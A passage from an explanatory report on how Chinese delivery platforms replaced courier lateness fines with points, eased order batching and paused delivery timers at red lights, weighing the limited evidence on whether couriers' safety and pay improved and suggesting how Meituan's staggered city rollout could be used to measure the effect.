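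Under the points system, couriers gain points for arriving on time and lose them for arriving late. This system removes the direct fine, but lateness can still lower couriers' earnings if points affect bonuses or access to orders. If the deadlines stay the same, the change affects payments but not the dispatcher's inputs.

One courier's account in a state newspaper offers limited evidence that the dispatching itself has changed. In May 2026 the courier, named Li, told China Daily that the system used to assign up to 12 orders at once but now stopped at six or seven, with more reasonable deadlines. Li also said that late penalties had ended early that year, which is consistent with the companies' promises.

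In August 2026, Meituan, JD Food Delivery and Taobao Flash announced that they would stop counting time spent at red lights towards a courier's delivery time. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports that several cities were introducing the system. This directly changes an input, the time counted against a courier's deadline. Customers may wait slightly longer.

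Most of this evidence concerns what the platforms announced. A survey of 1,209 couriers, cited by TechNode, found that more than a third had been in an accident, but it predates the main changes, so it can't show their effect. No independent study appears to have measured whether accidents, hours or pay improved afterwards. Several changes also overlapped, so a simple comparison of 2024 with 2026 could not separate the effect of fewer fines from that of shorter shifts or smaller batches of orders.

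Meituan could probably answer part of the question from its own records. It ended fines for crowdsourced couriers first in Quanzhou, then in Nanning, Xinxiang and Nanchang from March 2025, and later in other cities. Comparing accidents and earnings in the early and late cities over the same months would help separate the effect of ending fines from nationwide changes, much as the Seattle study used drivers elsewhere in Washington as a comparison group.
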